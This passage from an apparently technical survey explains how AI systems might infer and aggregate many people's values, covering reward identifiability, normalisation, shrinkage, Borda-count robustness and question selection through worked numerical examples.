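| Freedom-minded Dana | 0.4 × 1.0 | 0.6 × (−0.2) | +0.28 |

The first Dana puts safety well above freedom. The second puts freedom first but thinks the redesign greatly improves safety and barely restricts anyone. A system that only had to choose for Dana would recommend the redesign in either case.

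Eli gives safety a weight of 0.2 and freedom a weight of 0.8, and judges the redesign at 0.1 for safety and −0.2 for freedom, for a total of −0.14. A rule that adds Dana's and Eli's utilities gets +0.14 and approves the redesign, whichever version of Dana is real. A rule that averages weights and judgements separately, as the method of Lera Leri et al. does at *p* = 2, gets −0.05 with the safety-minded Dana and rejects the redesign, but gets +0.025 with the freedom-minded Dana and approves it, even though Dana's choices cannot show which version is real.

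The units used to measure a judgement cause the same confusion. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driver choosing between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency, measured in time, and −2.0 on sustainability, measured in fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. If an analyst halves the unit of time, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2, and equal weights produce the same two totals. The analyst would then describe the same driver as weighting the two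 values equally. Comparing two drivers' weights makes sense only if the analyst used the same units for both.

### Values and errors of reasoning

People also make mistakes, and an observer who sees only behaviour has to decide which choices express what a person wants and which are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann split the person into two parts. A reward function *R* records what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which includes the person's biases, turns those wants into behaviour. The person's behaviour, or policy, is $\pi = p(R)$, and the observer wants to recover *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so any difficulty in recovering *R* cannot come from missing data.

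Even then, any reward function fits. For whatever *R* the observer proposes, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then construct three pairs that are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself:

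- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants only to behave this way, and at each step takes the action with the greatest immediate reward.
- The person wants *not* to behave this way, and at each step takes the action with the least immediate reward.

A fourth pair is more troubling because it need not look degenerate. It reverses both parts of the correct account of a person's wants and biases, so that the person supposedly wants the opposite of everything they really want, and plans so badly that they achieve the opposite of those supposed wants. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour as the correct one and is about as long. The Bradley-Terry formula allows a small version of this reversal, since a decisiveness of −2 with a difference of −0.5 gives the same probabilities as +2 with +0.5. An AI system that acted on the reversed account would pursue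 what the person most wants to avoid.

The other half of the argument is that the account we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this half as mostly qualitative. One objection to it is that the degenerate pairs contain a description of Ben's behaviour, and the shortest way to describe his behaviour may be to describe his values and his mistakes. In that case, simplicity would favour the right account even though it is complicated.

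Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning suggests that the reasonable account must also specify how far Ben falls short of his own goals in each situation, while the degenerate pairs make this shortfall the same everywhere. The extra information makes the account longer unless some short procedure can extract it from his behaviour. The two researchers take the long failure to find such a procedure as evidence, though not proof, that none exists. The objection is also weak against the reversed pair. Its length might differ from that of the reasonable account by a few symbols, but nothing guarantees that the shorter one is correct.

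They conclude that inference needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. One is that people are close to optimal. The other is that the observer knows what people want in some tasks, can learn their biases there, and can apply what it has learned elsewhere. Both avoid the impossibility result. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that approximated one.

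They also point out that fitting the planner and the rewards together, with no further assumption, cannot rule out the reversed pair. More generally, estimating two unknowns in one optimisation does not make either identifiable.

Other work supports the need for assumptions and shows that bad ones can do harm. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer that wrongly assumes a person is rational can end up worse off than if it had learned nothing, whereas one with a correct model of the person's irrationality can extract extra information from their mistakes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that its general analysis of what behaviour leaves undetermined stays largely the same when the observer has prior knowledge of the likely rewards.

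In a group, a normative assumption also affects whose preferences count. Suppose the designers attribute Ben's preference for the loose limit to overconfidence in his driving, and Ana's preference for the strict one to a real concern for safety. They then discard Ben's preference before applying the aggregation rule, whatever his person weight. If they instead attribute Ana's preference to an exaggerated fear of accidents, they discard hers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambling. A single standard of rationality for a whole population is therefore likely to suit some members better than others.

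### When people do not know their options

Sometimes a richer model of the person does correct the estimate. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food chain. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the chain. An observer who assumes that she knows every route concludes that she prefers the chain.

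Rane and colleagues infer two things at once, the reward *R* and the person's own simplified picture of how the world works, $\tilde T$, from the observed path $\zeta$:

$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta)\;\propto\; P(\zeta \mid R,\tilde T)\;P(R,\tilde T)$$

The standard method fixes $\tilde T$ at the true layout and infers only *R*. Rane and colleagues compared it with the joint method in three simulated mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks that contained shortcuts. In the hardest case, the simulated walker preferred pink but didn't understand the shortcuts. It could reach pink without them in only one maze, so it went to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that yellow was worth more, while the joint method correctly inferred that pink was. When the walker understood the shortcuts, the two methods did equally well. The joint method's answers were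 much closer to those of 100 people who watched the same paths and said which goal the walker preferred.

The joint method succeeded because its task was narrow. The walker either understood the shortcuts or did not, and one maze offered a real choice between the goals. If Alice had only faced mazes in which pink was out of reach, her paths would have been consistent with either preference, and the answer would have depended on the prior $P(R,\tilde T)$. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not apply here because it assumes an observer who allows any planner, and Rane and colleagues allow very few.

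Errors of this kind do not average out across a group if many people lack the same information. Imagine a neighbourhood where ten residents are like Alice and eight prefer the chain. All eighteen go to the chain, so the standard method infers that they all prefer it, although a majority would rather have the bakery. A larger sample would only increase confidence in the wrong answer, and changing the person weights would not help, because the method estimates that every resident prefers the chain.

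### Normalising by range or variance

A simple way to remove differences in decisiveness is to put everyone's utilities on the same scale before adding them. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1:

$$\tilde u_i(a)=\frac{u_i(a)-\min_c u_i(c)}{\max_c u_i(c)-\min_c u_i(c)}$$

Decisiveness multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels. If X and Y are the only options, A's preference for X becomes +1 and B's preference for Y becomes −1. The result is a tie, as in a vote with one supporter on each side.

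With more than two options, the result depends on which options are listed. Suppose the designers add a third option, Z, which A detests and B ranks halfway between X and Y. If A's estimated utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and −3, they normalise to 1, 0.75 and 0. B's are 0, 1 and 0.5. Y now wins with 1.75, against 1 for X and 0.5 for Z. If B is the one who detests Z and A ranks it in the middle, X can win instead. Z loses in both cases, but the designers' decision to include it determines whether X or Y wins.

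In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue for equalising the variance of people's utilities because they think this gives everyone an equal say. The method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options. It can give very different results from range normalisation. Suppose there are 100 options, of which Fay likes one and Gus likes 50 others. Each has a utility of 1 for every option they like and 0 for the rest, and the choice is between Fay's favourite and one of Gus's. After range normalisation, the difference in utility between these two options is 1 for each person, so they tie. Fay's standard deviation is about 0.1 and Gus's is 0.5, so after variance normalisation the difference is about 10 for Fay and 2 for Gus, and Fay wins.

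A defender could say that Gus has 50 ways to get what he likes and Fay has only one. But if the planners shorten the list to the two contested options, both standard deviations are 0.5 and the two tie again. Adding near-copies of existing options also changes the variance, though it barely changes the range.

Range normalisation assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally for everyone, and variance normalisation assumes the same of the typical spread. A utilitarian who thinks that some people have more at stake will reject both, because they give a resident who would barely notice the outcome as much influence as one who might lose her home. Someone who doubts that utilities are comparable can still accept either as a rule of fairness, like giving everyone one vote. On that reading, the designers are deciding how much influence each person gets rather than estimating how much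 each person cares, and they should defend the choice as they would defend a set of person weights.

### Asking richer questions

Another approach is to collect evidence that ordinary comparisons don't provide. Asking "how much better?" gives a number, but John's 5 may represent a different strength of preference from Jane's. Asking people to choose between gambles reveals how large one of a person's preferences is relative to another, but doesn't give different people a common unit.

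Designers could separate decisiveness from strength of preference by asking a question whose stakes are the same for everyone. Suppose they ask A and B many times whether they would like a trip to be ten minutes shorter, and assume that this is worth 1 unit of utility to each of them. A says yes 88 per cent of the time and B 62 per cent, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives decisiveness values of 2 for A and 0.5 for B. Dividing the estimates of +1.0 and −0.6 by these values recovers the true differences of +0.5 and −1.2, and the group correctly chooses Y. Shah and colleagues use the same method to learn a person's biases from tasks where they already know what the person wants.

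The correction is only as reliable as the assumption about the ten minutes. If they are worth 2 units to B, B's decisiveness is 0.25 and the difference is −2.4. If they are worth less than about 0.42 to B, the group should choose X. Using money as the common measure has the same problem, since anyone who thinks a euro matters more to a poor person than to a rich one will dispute it. Solidago, a system that scores online content from many people's comparisons, instead builds its common scale from items that more than one person has judged.

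Richer questions can also help separate weights from judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues collect comparisons for one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, and learn the judgements from those before estimating anyone's weights. They assume that the group shares its judgements, so the problem described earlier with security and gun control applies here too. The separate comparisons also do not fix the unit of each judgement, so the designers still have to choose one and use it for everyone.

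### Rules that need no common scale

A third approach is to choose an aggregation rule that does not use the missing information. Ranking-based voting uses only each person's ranking of the options, which choices reveal if people's errors are only random noise. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Alamdari and colleagues extend such rules to AI systems that make long sequences of decisions.

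Alamdari and colleagues study a setting where everyone agrees on the possible situations, the available actions and their likely effects, but each person has a different reward function. The group has to choose a policy, which specifies what the system does in each situation and may involve chance. Adding up the rewards would bring back the problem of scale, since doubling one person's rewards can change the group's policy even though it doesn't change which policy that person likes best. Ranking the policies avoids this but looks impractical. In their experiment, which had 243 situations and 6 actions, there are about $10^{189}$ policies even if we count only those that don't involve chance.

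They solve this by replacing counting with volume:

1. They describe each policy by how often it leads the system to take each action in each situation. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-sided solid.
2. A person's expected reward from a policy is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the person's reward for that action in that situation.
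3. To find out how highly person *i* ranks a policy $\pi$, they calculate the share of the solid's volume that contains policies no better for that person. They write this share as $F_i(J_i(\pi))$, where $J_i(\pi)$ is the person's expected reward. A share of 0.8 means that the policy is at least as good for the person as 80 per cent of all policies.
4. They apply a voting rule to the shares. The Borda rule chooses the policy with the largest sum of shares. The maximum-quantile rule chooses one that makes the smallest share as large as possible.

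Multiplying a person's rewards by 2 or adding 10 to them leaves every share unchanged, so neither decisiveness nor the zero point can affect the votes. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt approval voting, in which a person approves every policy above a chosen share, and a veto rule under which any fraction of the group can block the same fraction of the policies.

The maximum-quantile rule guarantees everyone a share of at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The policy at the solid's centre of mass achieves this without using anyone's preferences, so the rule searches for a better one. It tries a value for the share, calculates the reward each person would need to reach it, and checks whether any policy gives everyone the reward they need. If one does, it tries a higher value.

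In the experiment, a system inspected five warehouses, one at a time, to prevent incidents. Each simulated person cared about particular warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a different random factor. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's returns, which is higher when nobody does badly.

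| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With five people, who each cared about a different warehouse, the utilitarian rule almost ignored one of them. This shows how much damage arbitrary scales can do, but it is weaker evidence for voting by volume. Alamdari and colleagues calculated both measures from range-normalised returns, which put the outcomes on a common scale, but they applied the utilitarian and egalitarian rules to returns that were not normalised. They did not test whether normalising the returns for those two rules, a simpler remedy, would work as well. And if the random factors represented real differences in how much people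 suffer from an incident, ignoring those differences would be a mistake.

In the case of A and B, such rules cannot take into account that B has more than twice as much at stake as A. If the only decision is how often to choose X rather than Y, a policy that chooses X with probability *x* gives A a share of *x* and B a share of 1 − *x*. The Borda sum is 1 for every policy, so the Borda rule ranks all policies equally. The maximum-quantile rule selects the policy that chooses X and Y with equal probability.

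These rules still compare people, but by rank instead of utility. Under the Borda rule, moving one person up from the 50th to the 60th percentile of policies makes up for moving another down from the 60th to the 50th. The percentiles also depend on how the designers list the actions. If they list two versions of Y that are identical for both people, the possible policies fill a triangle instead of a line, and more of them have a low chance of X. A's share becomes $1-(1-x)^2$ and B's becomes $(1-x)^2$. The two shares are equal when *x* is about 0.29, so the maximum-quantile rule now chooses X 29 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

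A tie-break can also reintroduce the need for a common scale. Many policies may satisfy the maximum-quantile rule, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest sum of expected returns. That sum depends on the scale of the returns unless the designers normalise them first.

Rankings also don't protect against errors about what people want. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the system has recovered each person's reward function accurately, apart from its scale and zero point. If the system infers that Alice dislikes the bakery when she just doesn't know about the courtyard, it will rank her policies wrongly, and if it reverses her rewards, a share of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Designers who have chosen a rank-based rule can therefore drop most questions about how much ten minutes are worth and put that effort into finding out what people know about their options.

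## Estimation error and the choice of aggregation rule

Any estimate of what people want will contain errors. How much harm these errors do depends on what the estimation step outputs and which aggregation rule uses that output. Under some conditions, separate teams can work on estimation and aggregation without making the result any worse.

### When separate steps lose nothing

Suppose a group has already agreed on its aim. Let $\theta$ stand for everyone's value systems taken together, and let $W(a,\theta)$ measure how well option *a* serves the aim if $\theta$ is correct. Given the data *D*, the best option is

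$$a^*=\arg\max_a \int W(a,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Here $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the probability of each possible $\theta$ given the data. The estimation team can calculate these probabilities without knowing *W*, and the aggregation team can then choose an option without seeing the data. A single team that designed both steps together could not choose better, because the probabilities contain all the information in the data about people's values.

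This argument depends on four conditions. The aim must be fixed, including the person weights and any convention for comparing people's utilities. The estimation team must pass on the joint probabilities for everyone. Data collection must be finished, so that nobody is still deciding what to ask. And people must give the same answers whatever rule the designers use.

Most systems pass on only one estimate per person. A utilitarian rule loses nothing by this if the estimate is the person's average utility for each option, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. (Averaging weights and judgements separately is not enough. For the two possible versions of Dana, it gives the redesign an advantage of 0.29, although both versions give 0.28.)

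An egalitarian rule generally loses information when it is applied to each person's average utility. Suppose option X gives each of two people a utility of 0.45, while option Y gives one of them 1 and the other 0, with each equally likely to get the 1. Each person's average utility under Y is 0.5, so an egalitarian rule applied to the averages picks Y. But someone is certain to get 0 under Y, so a rule that maximises the expected utility of the worse-off person picks X.

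Passing on a separate distribution for each person would not solve the problem. In all three cases below, each person has even odds of getting 1 or 0 under Y:

| Utilities under Y | Expected utility of the worse-off person | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One person gets 1 and the other 0 | 0 | X |
| The two are independent | 0.25 | X |
| Both get 1 or both get 0 | 0.5 | Y |

An estimation team that models people one at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

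A defender of Y could reply that it is fair because both people have an equal chance of getting everything. An egalitarian, they could say, should compare people's prospects rather than their results, and a prospect worth 0.5 is better than a certain 0.45. This reply is most convincing when a coin toss will decide who gains. Here the odds only describe the system's ignorance, and one of the two people already stands to get nothing and may know it. If the system stays ignorant in the same way over many decisions, the same person could lose every time, whereas repeated coin tosses would tend to spread the losses. The estimation team cannot know what to deliver until someone settles this moral question, because a designer who accepts the reply needs only average utilities, while one who rejects it needs the joint distribution.

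A full joint distribution is also often too large to compute. Hoang suggests approximating it or drawing a manageable number of samples. If each sample contains a possible value system for every person, the aggregation team can evaluate each option in each sample and average the results, which preserves how people's values are related. But 1,000 samples have about a 90 per cent chance of missing a disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This may matter little under a utilitarian rule but a great deal under a rule that protects the worst-off, so the estimation team still benefits from knowing the rule when it decides what to sample.

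### Shrinkage as a hidden weight

Statisticians often reduce error by shrinking estimates, which means pulling each person's estimate towards the group mean, and pulling harder when there is less data on that person. In a simple model, people's true values vary around a mean *m* with variance $\tau^2$, and each answer adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate for a person whose $n_i$ answers average $\bar y_i$ is then

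$$\hat v_i=m+\frac{n_i}{n_i+k}\,(\bar y_i-m),\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

If *k* is 4, someone with 40 answers keeps 0.91 of their deviation from the mean, while someone with 4 answers keeps 0.50. Both nominally count equally, but a change in the first person's average answer moves the group result 1.8 times as far as the same change in the second person's.

This can change the decision on Ana and Ben's street. Suppose the average weight on safety in their town is 0.5. Ana's 4 answers average 0.8 and Ben's 40 answers average 0.2. Without shrinkage, their mean weight is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.444, so the strict limit wins. Shrinkage changes Ana's weight to 0.65 and Ben's to 0.23, so the mean falls to 0.439 and the loose limit wins.

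For a utilitarian with an accurate model of the town, this is correct. Someone whose answers average 0.8 over only four questions quite likely has a lower true weight, and 0.65 is the best guess. But if the group gave everyone the same person weight because it wanted them to have an equal say, Ana has less influence than it intended. Multiplying her person weight by 1.8 would restore her influence but also magnify the noise in her answers, so asking her more questions would be better.

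The model may also be wrong about who resembles whom. Suppose 100 night-shift workers each give 4 answers, and all their answers together average 0.8. Those 400 answers leave little doubt that these workers care more about safety than the rest of the town. Yet shrinking each worker's estimate towards 0.5 gives the group an average of 0.65. Adding more night-shift workers with 4 answers each would not correct this, but estimating a separate mean for night-shift workers would. Shrinkage makes people look more alike than they are, so a rule that protects the person furthest from the consensus will rely on too low an estimate of that person's distance from it. Shrinkage also gives people who answer few questions a reason to exaggerate.

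Giving more influence to voters with more evidence can make sense when they are all trying to identify the same correct answer. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) examines voting rules that use counts of the evidence behind each vote, and finds that even inaccurate counts can have significant value. Ana's case is different because the designers lack evidence about what she wants, though she may know it perfectly well herself.

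### Virtual democracy

The idea of choosing an aggregation rule for its tolerance of estimation errors comes from research on virtual democracy, which uses a model of each person to predict how they would vote and counts the predictions as votes. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) applied virtual democracy to dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid harming someone. They learned a model of each voter from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, about 14 per person. They then merged the models into one summary of society's preferences and applied a voting rule to the rankings that the summary predicted for each new dilemma.

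They proved that the choice of rule hardly matters under the summary model, in which each option has a typical utility plus random variation of the same size for every option. If option *a* has a higher typical utility than option *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking will therefore include the option with the highest typical utility among its winners.

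This does not mean that the rule is unimportant for the voters themselves. Suppose 55 people rank three options A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A, but the Borda count gives B 145 points and A only 110. The summary model cannot represent this group, because it cannot put B above C every time while putting A above each of them only 55 per cent of the time. After the merger, all the usual rules accept the same winner, so the way the designers fitted the summary has already settled the disagreement between the rules. (A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can similarly end up ranking options by their Borda scores.)

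In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues kept the individual models separate. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. Staff allocated each donation by hand, and on busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100. Twenty per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. An algorithm could direct more food to needier places, but volunteers might then have to drive further.

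The design had three parts:

1. Each participant built a model of how to allocate donations. They could train it by comparing pairs of possible recipients, set the importance of each factor themselves, or try both and choose the model that suited them better.
2. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings.
3. The system explained its recommendations to the staff by showing each recipient's Borda score, its average rank among each group of participants, and the features that made it stand out.

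The researchers began with 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff members, of whom 15 completed all the individual sessions. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs and regarded the resulting algorithm as fair. In a test on past donations, it distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. This is encouraging, but the group was small and had volunteered for the study, and the people who ate the food took part only through the staff of the recipient organisations. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed, in which case the estimation step partly changed what it was supposed to measure.

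### Why the Borda count tolerates prediction errors

They chose the Borda count partly because of a result by Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. In the food charity's system, the models predicted about 90 per cent of people's comparisons correctly. Kahng and colleagues asked which rules would usually give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones. They assumed that each voter *i* has a true ranking $\sigma_i^*$ and that the system predicts a ranking $\sigma_i$ with probability

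$$P(\sigma_i\mid\sigma_i^*)\;\propto\;\phi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\sigma_i^*)}$$

Here *d* is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings order differently. Predictions are nearly perfect when $\phi$ is close to 0 and random when it is 1. An accuracy of 90 per cent could mean small or large errors, depending on which comparisons the researchers tested. If the compared options were neighbours in the true ranking, $\phi$ would be 0.11. If they were in first and tenth place, $\phi$ would be about 0.71, and the system would misorder neighbours about 42 per cent of the time.

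Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true average scores are far enough apart, and that the risk falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. A prediction that moves an option down one place lowers its score from that voter by only one point. Large displacements are rare, since the chance that an option moves down by *s* or more places is at most $\phi^s/(1-\phi)$.

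Pairwise-majority rules can fail even when the true majorities are large. These rules compare two options at a time and, if the results form a consistent order, return that order. Suppose there are ten options and 100 voters. Sixty voters put P first and Q second, while forty put Q first and P last, so P beats Q by 60 votes to 40. If $\phi$ is 0.25, the system has a one-in-five chance of misordering any two options that a voter ranks next to each other. It will wrongly put Q above P for about 12 of the 60 voters, but will almost never make the opposite mistake for the other 40. On average, Q therefore wins by about 52 to 48. Adding voters in the same proportions makes this worse, and P's chance of winning drops from about one in five with 100 voters to about one in fifty with 1,000.

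A rule is robust in this sense if errors rarely change its result, whether or not that result serves the group's aim. A rule that always picked the first option on the list would be perfectly robust. In the example above, the Borda count gives Q 840 points and P 540 with the true rankings, so it would choose Q even without errors. If the group wants the option that a majority prefers, replacing the majority rule with the Borda count would only make the group choose the wrong option more reliably.

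Telling the aggregation team the error rate would help more. Sixty of the predicted rankings put both P and Q near the top, with P ahead in 48 and Q ahead in 12. If the team knows that a fifth of such predictions are reversed, it can work out that all 60 voters probably prefer P, since 80 per cent of 60 is 48. The majority rule then gives the right result.

Kahng and colleagues also simulated the Borda count with 100 voters and 40 options. It made no mistakes when $\phi$ was 0.3 or less, and at higher values mistakes became rarer as the difference in average scores grew. These simulations did not include pairwise-majority rules, so the comparison between the two kinds of rule is based on the proofs.

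The proofs and simulations also assume that errors are independent and that predictions are equally accurate for everyone. If the system misunderstands many people in the same way, as with the residents who did not know how to reach the bakery, adding voters will not help. If its accuracy varies between people, the effect is similar to shrinkage. When the system predicts a voter's choice between two options with 90 per cent accuracy, that voter adds an average of 0.8 votes to their preferred option's margin. At 60 per cent accuracy, the voter adds only 0.2 on average. Forty supporters of X predicted with 90 per cent accuracy would therefore usually defeat sixty supporters of Y predicted with 60 per cent accuracy.

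Later work has supported the Borda count, but for reasons that have little to do with prediction errors. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares how well different rules avoid options that a large enough group of voters could claim the right to block. A rule designed for this purpose did best, followed by the Borda count, with plurality voting last. The standard rules finished in the same order when they had access to all voters and options, so tolerance of missing information probably does not explain the Borda count's advantage. In the simulations of *Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (2026), the Borda count was the most robust of the classical methods in problems of medium complexity, where "robust" means that it performed consistently well with sincere voters.

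*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) is closer to the original question, since it studies which rule to use when the distribution of people's preferences is unknown. It considers decisions between two options and excludes any rule that might leave each person on the losing side at least half the time. If any distribution is possible, only weighted majority rules that cannot produce ties are certain to avoid this. The result narrows the choice of rule but does not determine the person weights.

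The Borda count also has a drawback, because removing losing options can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with two equally common rankings of five options, where *x* wins, but *y* wins if two of the losing options are removed. For the food charity, a recipient's chance of getting a donation could therefore depend on which other organisations were on the list that day.

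### Learning probabilities before applying preferences

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes the best formal case for separation. It compares two ways of building a system that predicts a yes-or-no outcome and then acts on the prediction. One trains the predictor to give accurate probabilities and uses the user's preferences only when choosing an action. The other builds the preferences into training by penalising some errors more than others.

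Suppose a system estimates whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, and showing a bad answer incurs a loss of 3 while withholding a good one incurs a loss of 1. The system should show an answer only if its probability of being acceptable is at least 3/(3+1), or 0.75. A predictor trained for accuracy gives half the answers a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, so the system shows the second half and the average loss is 0.4. A predictor trained with the losses built in may learn less about the difference between answers and give them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, in which case the system shows nothing and the average loss is 0.5. Changing the threshold would not recover the missing information.

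Gans proves that, under his assumptions, training for accuracy does at least as well for every user who maximises expected utility, whatever their preferences. More information never hurts such a user, and building preferences into training reduces the incentive to acquire it. His main assumptions are these:

- The outcome has two possible values, although he sketches an extension to more.
- Learning is costly, and building in preferences reduces the value of additional information during training. Gans shows that this can fail for common ways of penalising errors, so designers have to check it.
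- The two training methods produce predictions that can be ranked by how informative they are.
- Users can work out the best action from the probabilities at no cost.

When users find probabilities hard to use, building in preferences can be better, but according to Gans only if the attention saved is worth more than the information lost. He cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. A simple display, such as a few risk categories, might solve this without changing the training.

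Gans also considers a language model trained on one fixed weighting of criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If training pushed the model strongly towards that weighting and the desired weighting later changes, the model does worse than an idealised system that keeps a range of possible answers and selects among them afterwards. This supports leaving value weights and person weights adjustable when people may want to revise them.

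But the theorem does not settle the case of many people, because it separates facts about an outcome from one user's preferences. In value learning, the system has to estimate the preferences themselves and then apply a rule for combining them. Developers can check a predicted probability that an answer is acceptable against later judgements of that answer. They have no similar way to check how strongly Ben cares compared with Ana, because people's choices don't reveal a common scale.

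The assumption about ranking predictions is also much harder to meet. With a budget of 40 questions, designers could learn a lot about Ana or a lot about Ben, and neither set of answers is more informative for every purpose. Which set is more useful depends on the aggregation rule. Gans's result is therefore a good reason to keep the rule out of the formula that turns answers into estimates, but it does not show that designers can ignore the rule when deciding what to ask.

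### Choosing whom to ask

A question is useful to the group only if some possible answer would change its decision. In the notation used above, the value of question *q* is the expected improvement in the best available result:

$$V(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[W(a,\theta)\mid D,\text{answer}]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[W(a,\theta)\mid D]$$

Suppose a third resident, Hal, joins Ana and Ben. Ana's weight on safety is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.0, Ben's is known to be 0.2, and Hal's is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5. The strict limit's advantage for a person with weight *x* is 9*x* − 4. There is time for one question, which will reveal either Ana's weight or Hal's.

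| | Strict limit's advantage | Value of asking, utilitarian rule | Value of asking, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1.4 or +5.0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Hal | −0.4 or +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the strict limit is currently ahead by an average of 1.05. If Ana's weight turns out to be 0.6, the loose limit is ahead by 0.75, so asking her has an even chance of gaining 0.75. No answer from Hal would change the result. Under a majority vote, Ana supports the strict limit whatever her weight and Ben supports the loose one, so Hal's vote decides. Asking him raises the chance of choosing the majority's preferred option from 0.5 to 1. An estimation team that did not know the rule would probably ask Ana, because her weight is more uncertain, but under a majority vote her answer would not change the result.

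Designers can also ask fewer questions by settling for an approximate result. In *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) developed efficient ways to approximate the results of the Borda count and of the rule that picks an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. For the Borda count, this works because an option's average score depends only on how often a randomly chosen voter prefers it to another randomly chosen option. About 400 random comparisons are enough to estimate that frequency to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, whether there are a thousand voters or a million.

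Choosing one question at a time can miss useful combinations. If overturning a result would take unexpected answers from two people, each question has no value by itself, and a system that looks only one step ahead will stop too early. Questions chosen for one decision also don't necessarily help with the next. For example, the answers that settle the speed limit may reveal little about what people think of a new car park.

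Targeted questioning also asks some people many more questions than others, which brings back the problem of shrinkage. If the system asks Ana 40 questions because her answers could change the result, and asks her neighbours 4 each, her answers will move the group result further than theirs. A group that wants everyone to have an equal say would have to set a minimum number of questions per person, even if many of the answers could not affect the decision.

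## Combining weights and judgements, or combining verdicts

A group can combine people's value weights and judgements and then use the result to score an option, or it can score the option for each person first and then combine the scores. The two methods can lead to opposite decisions, even when everyone agrees about the option.

Suppose the council proposes removing the kerbs and traffic lights from Iris and Jack's street, so that cars and pedestrians share the space. Iris thinks the street would become slightly more dangerous, but that people would be much freer to use it as they like. Jack thinks the street would become much safer because drivers would slow down, but that having to drive at walking pace would make him slightly less free. They each rate the plan from −1 to +1 on two values, safety and freedom, and a negative total means the person would rather keep the street as it is.

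| | Safety: weight | Safety: judgement | Freedom: weight | Freedom: judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | +1.0 | −0.08 |
| Jack | 0.1 | +1.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| Average | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.40 |

Iris and Jack both reject the plan, but the group accepts it if their weights and judgements are averaged separately, as in the two-step method of Lera Leri et al. at *p* = 2. The numbers are invented, and the result follows from the scoring formula rather than from observing a real group.

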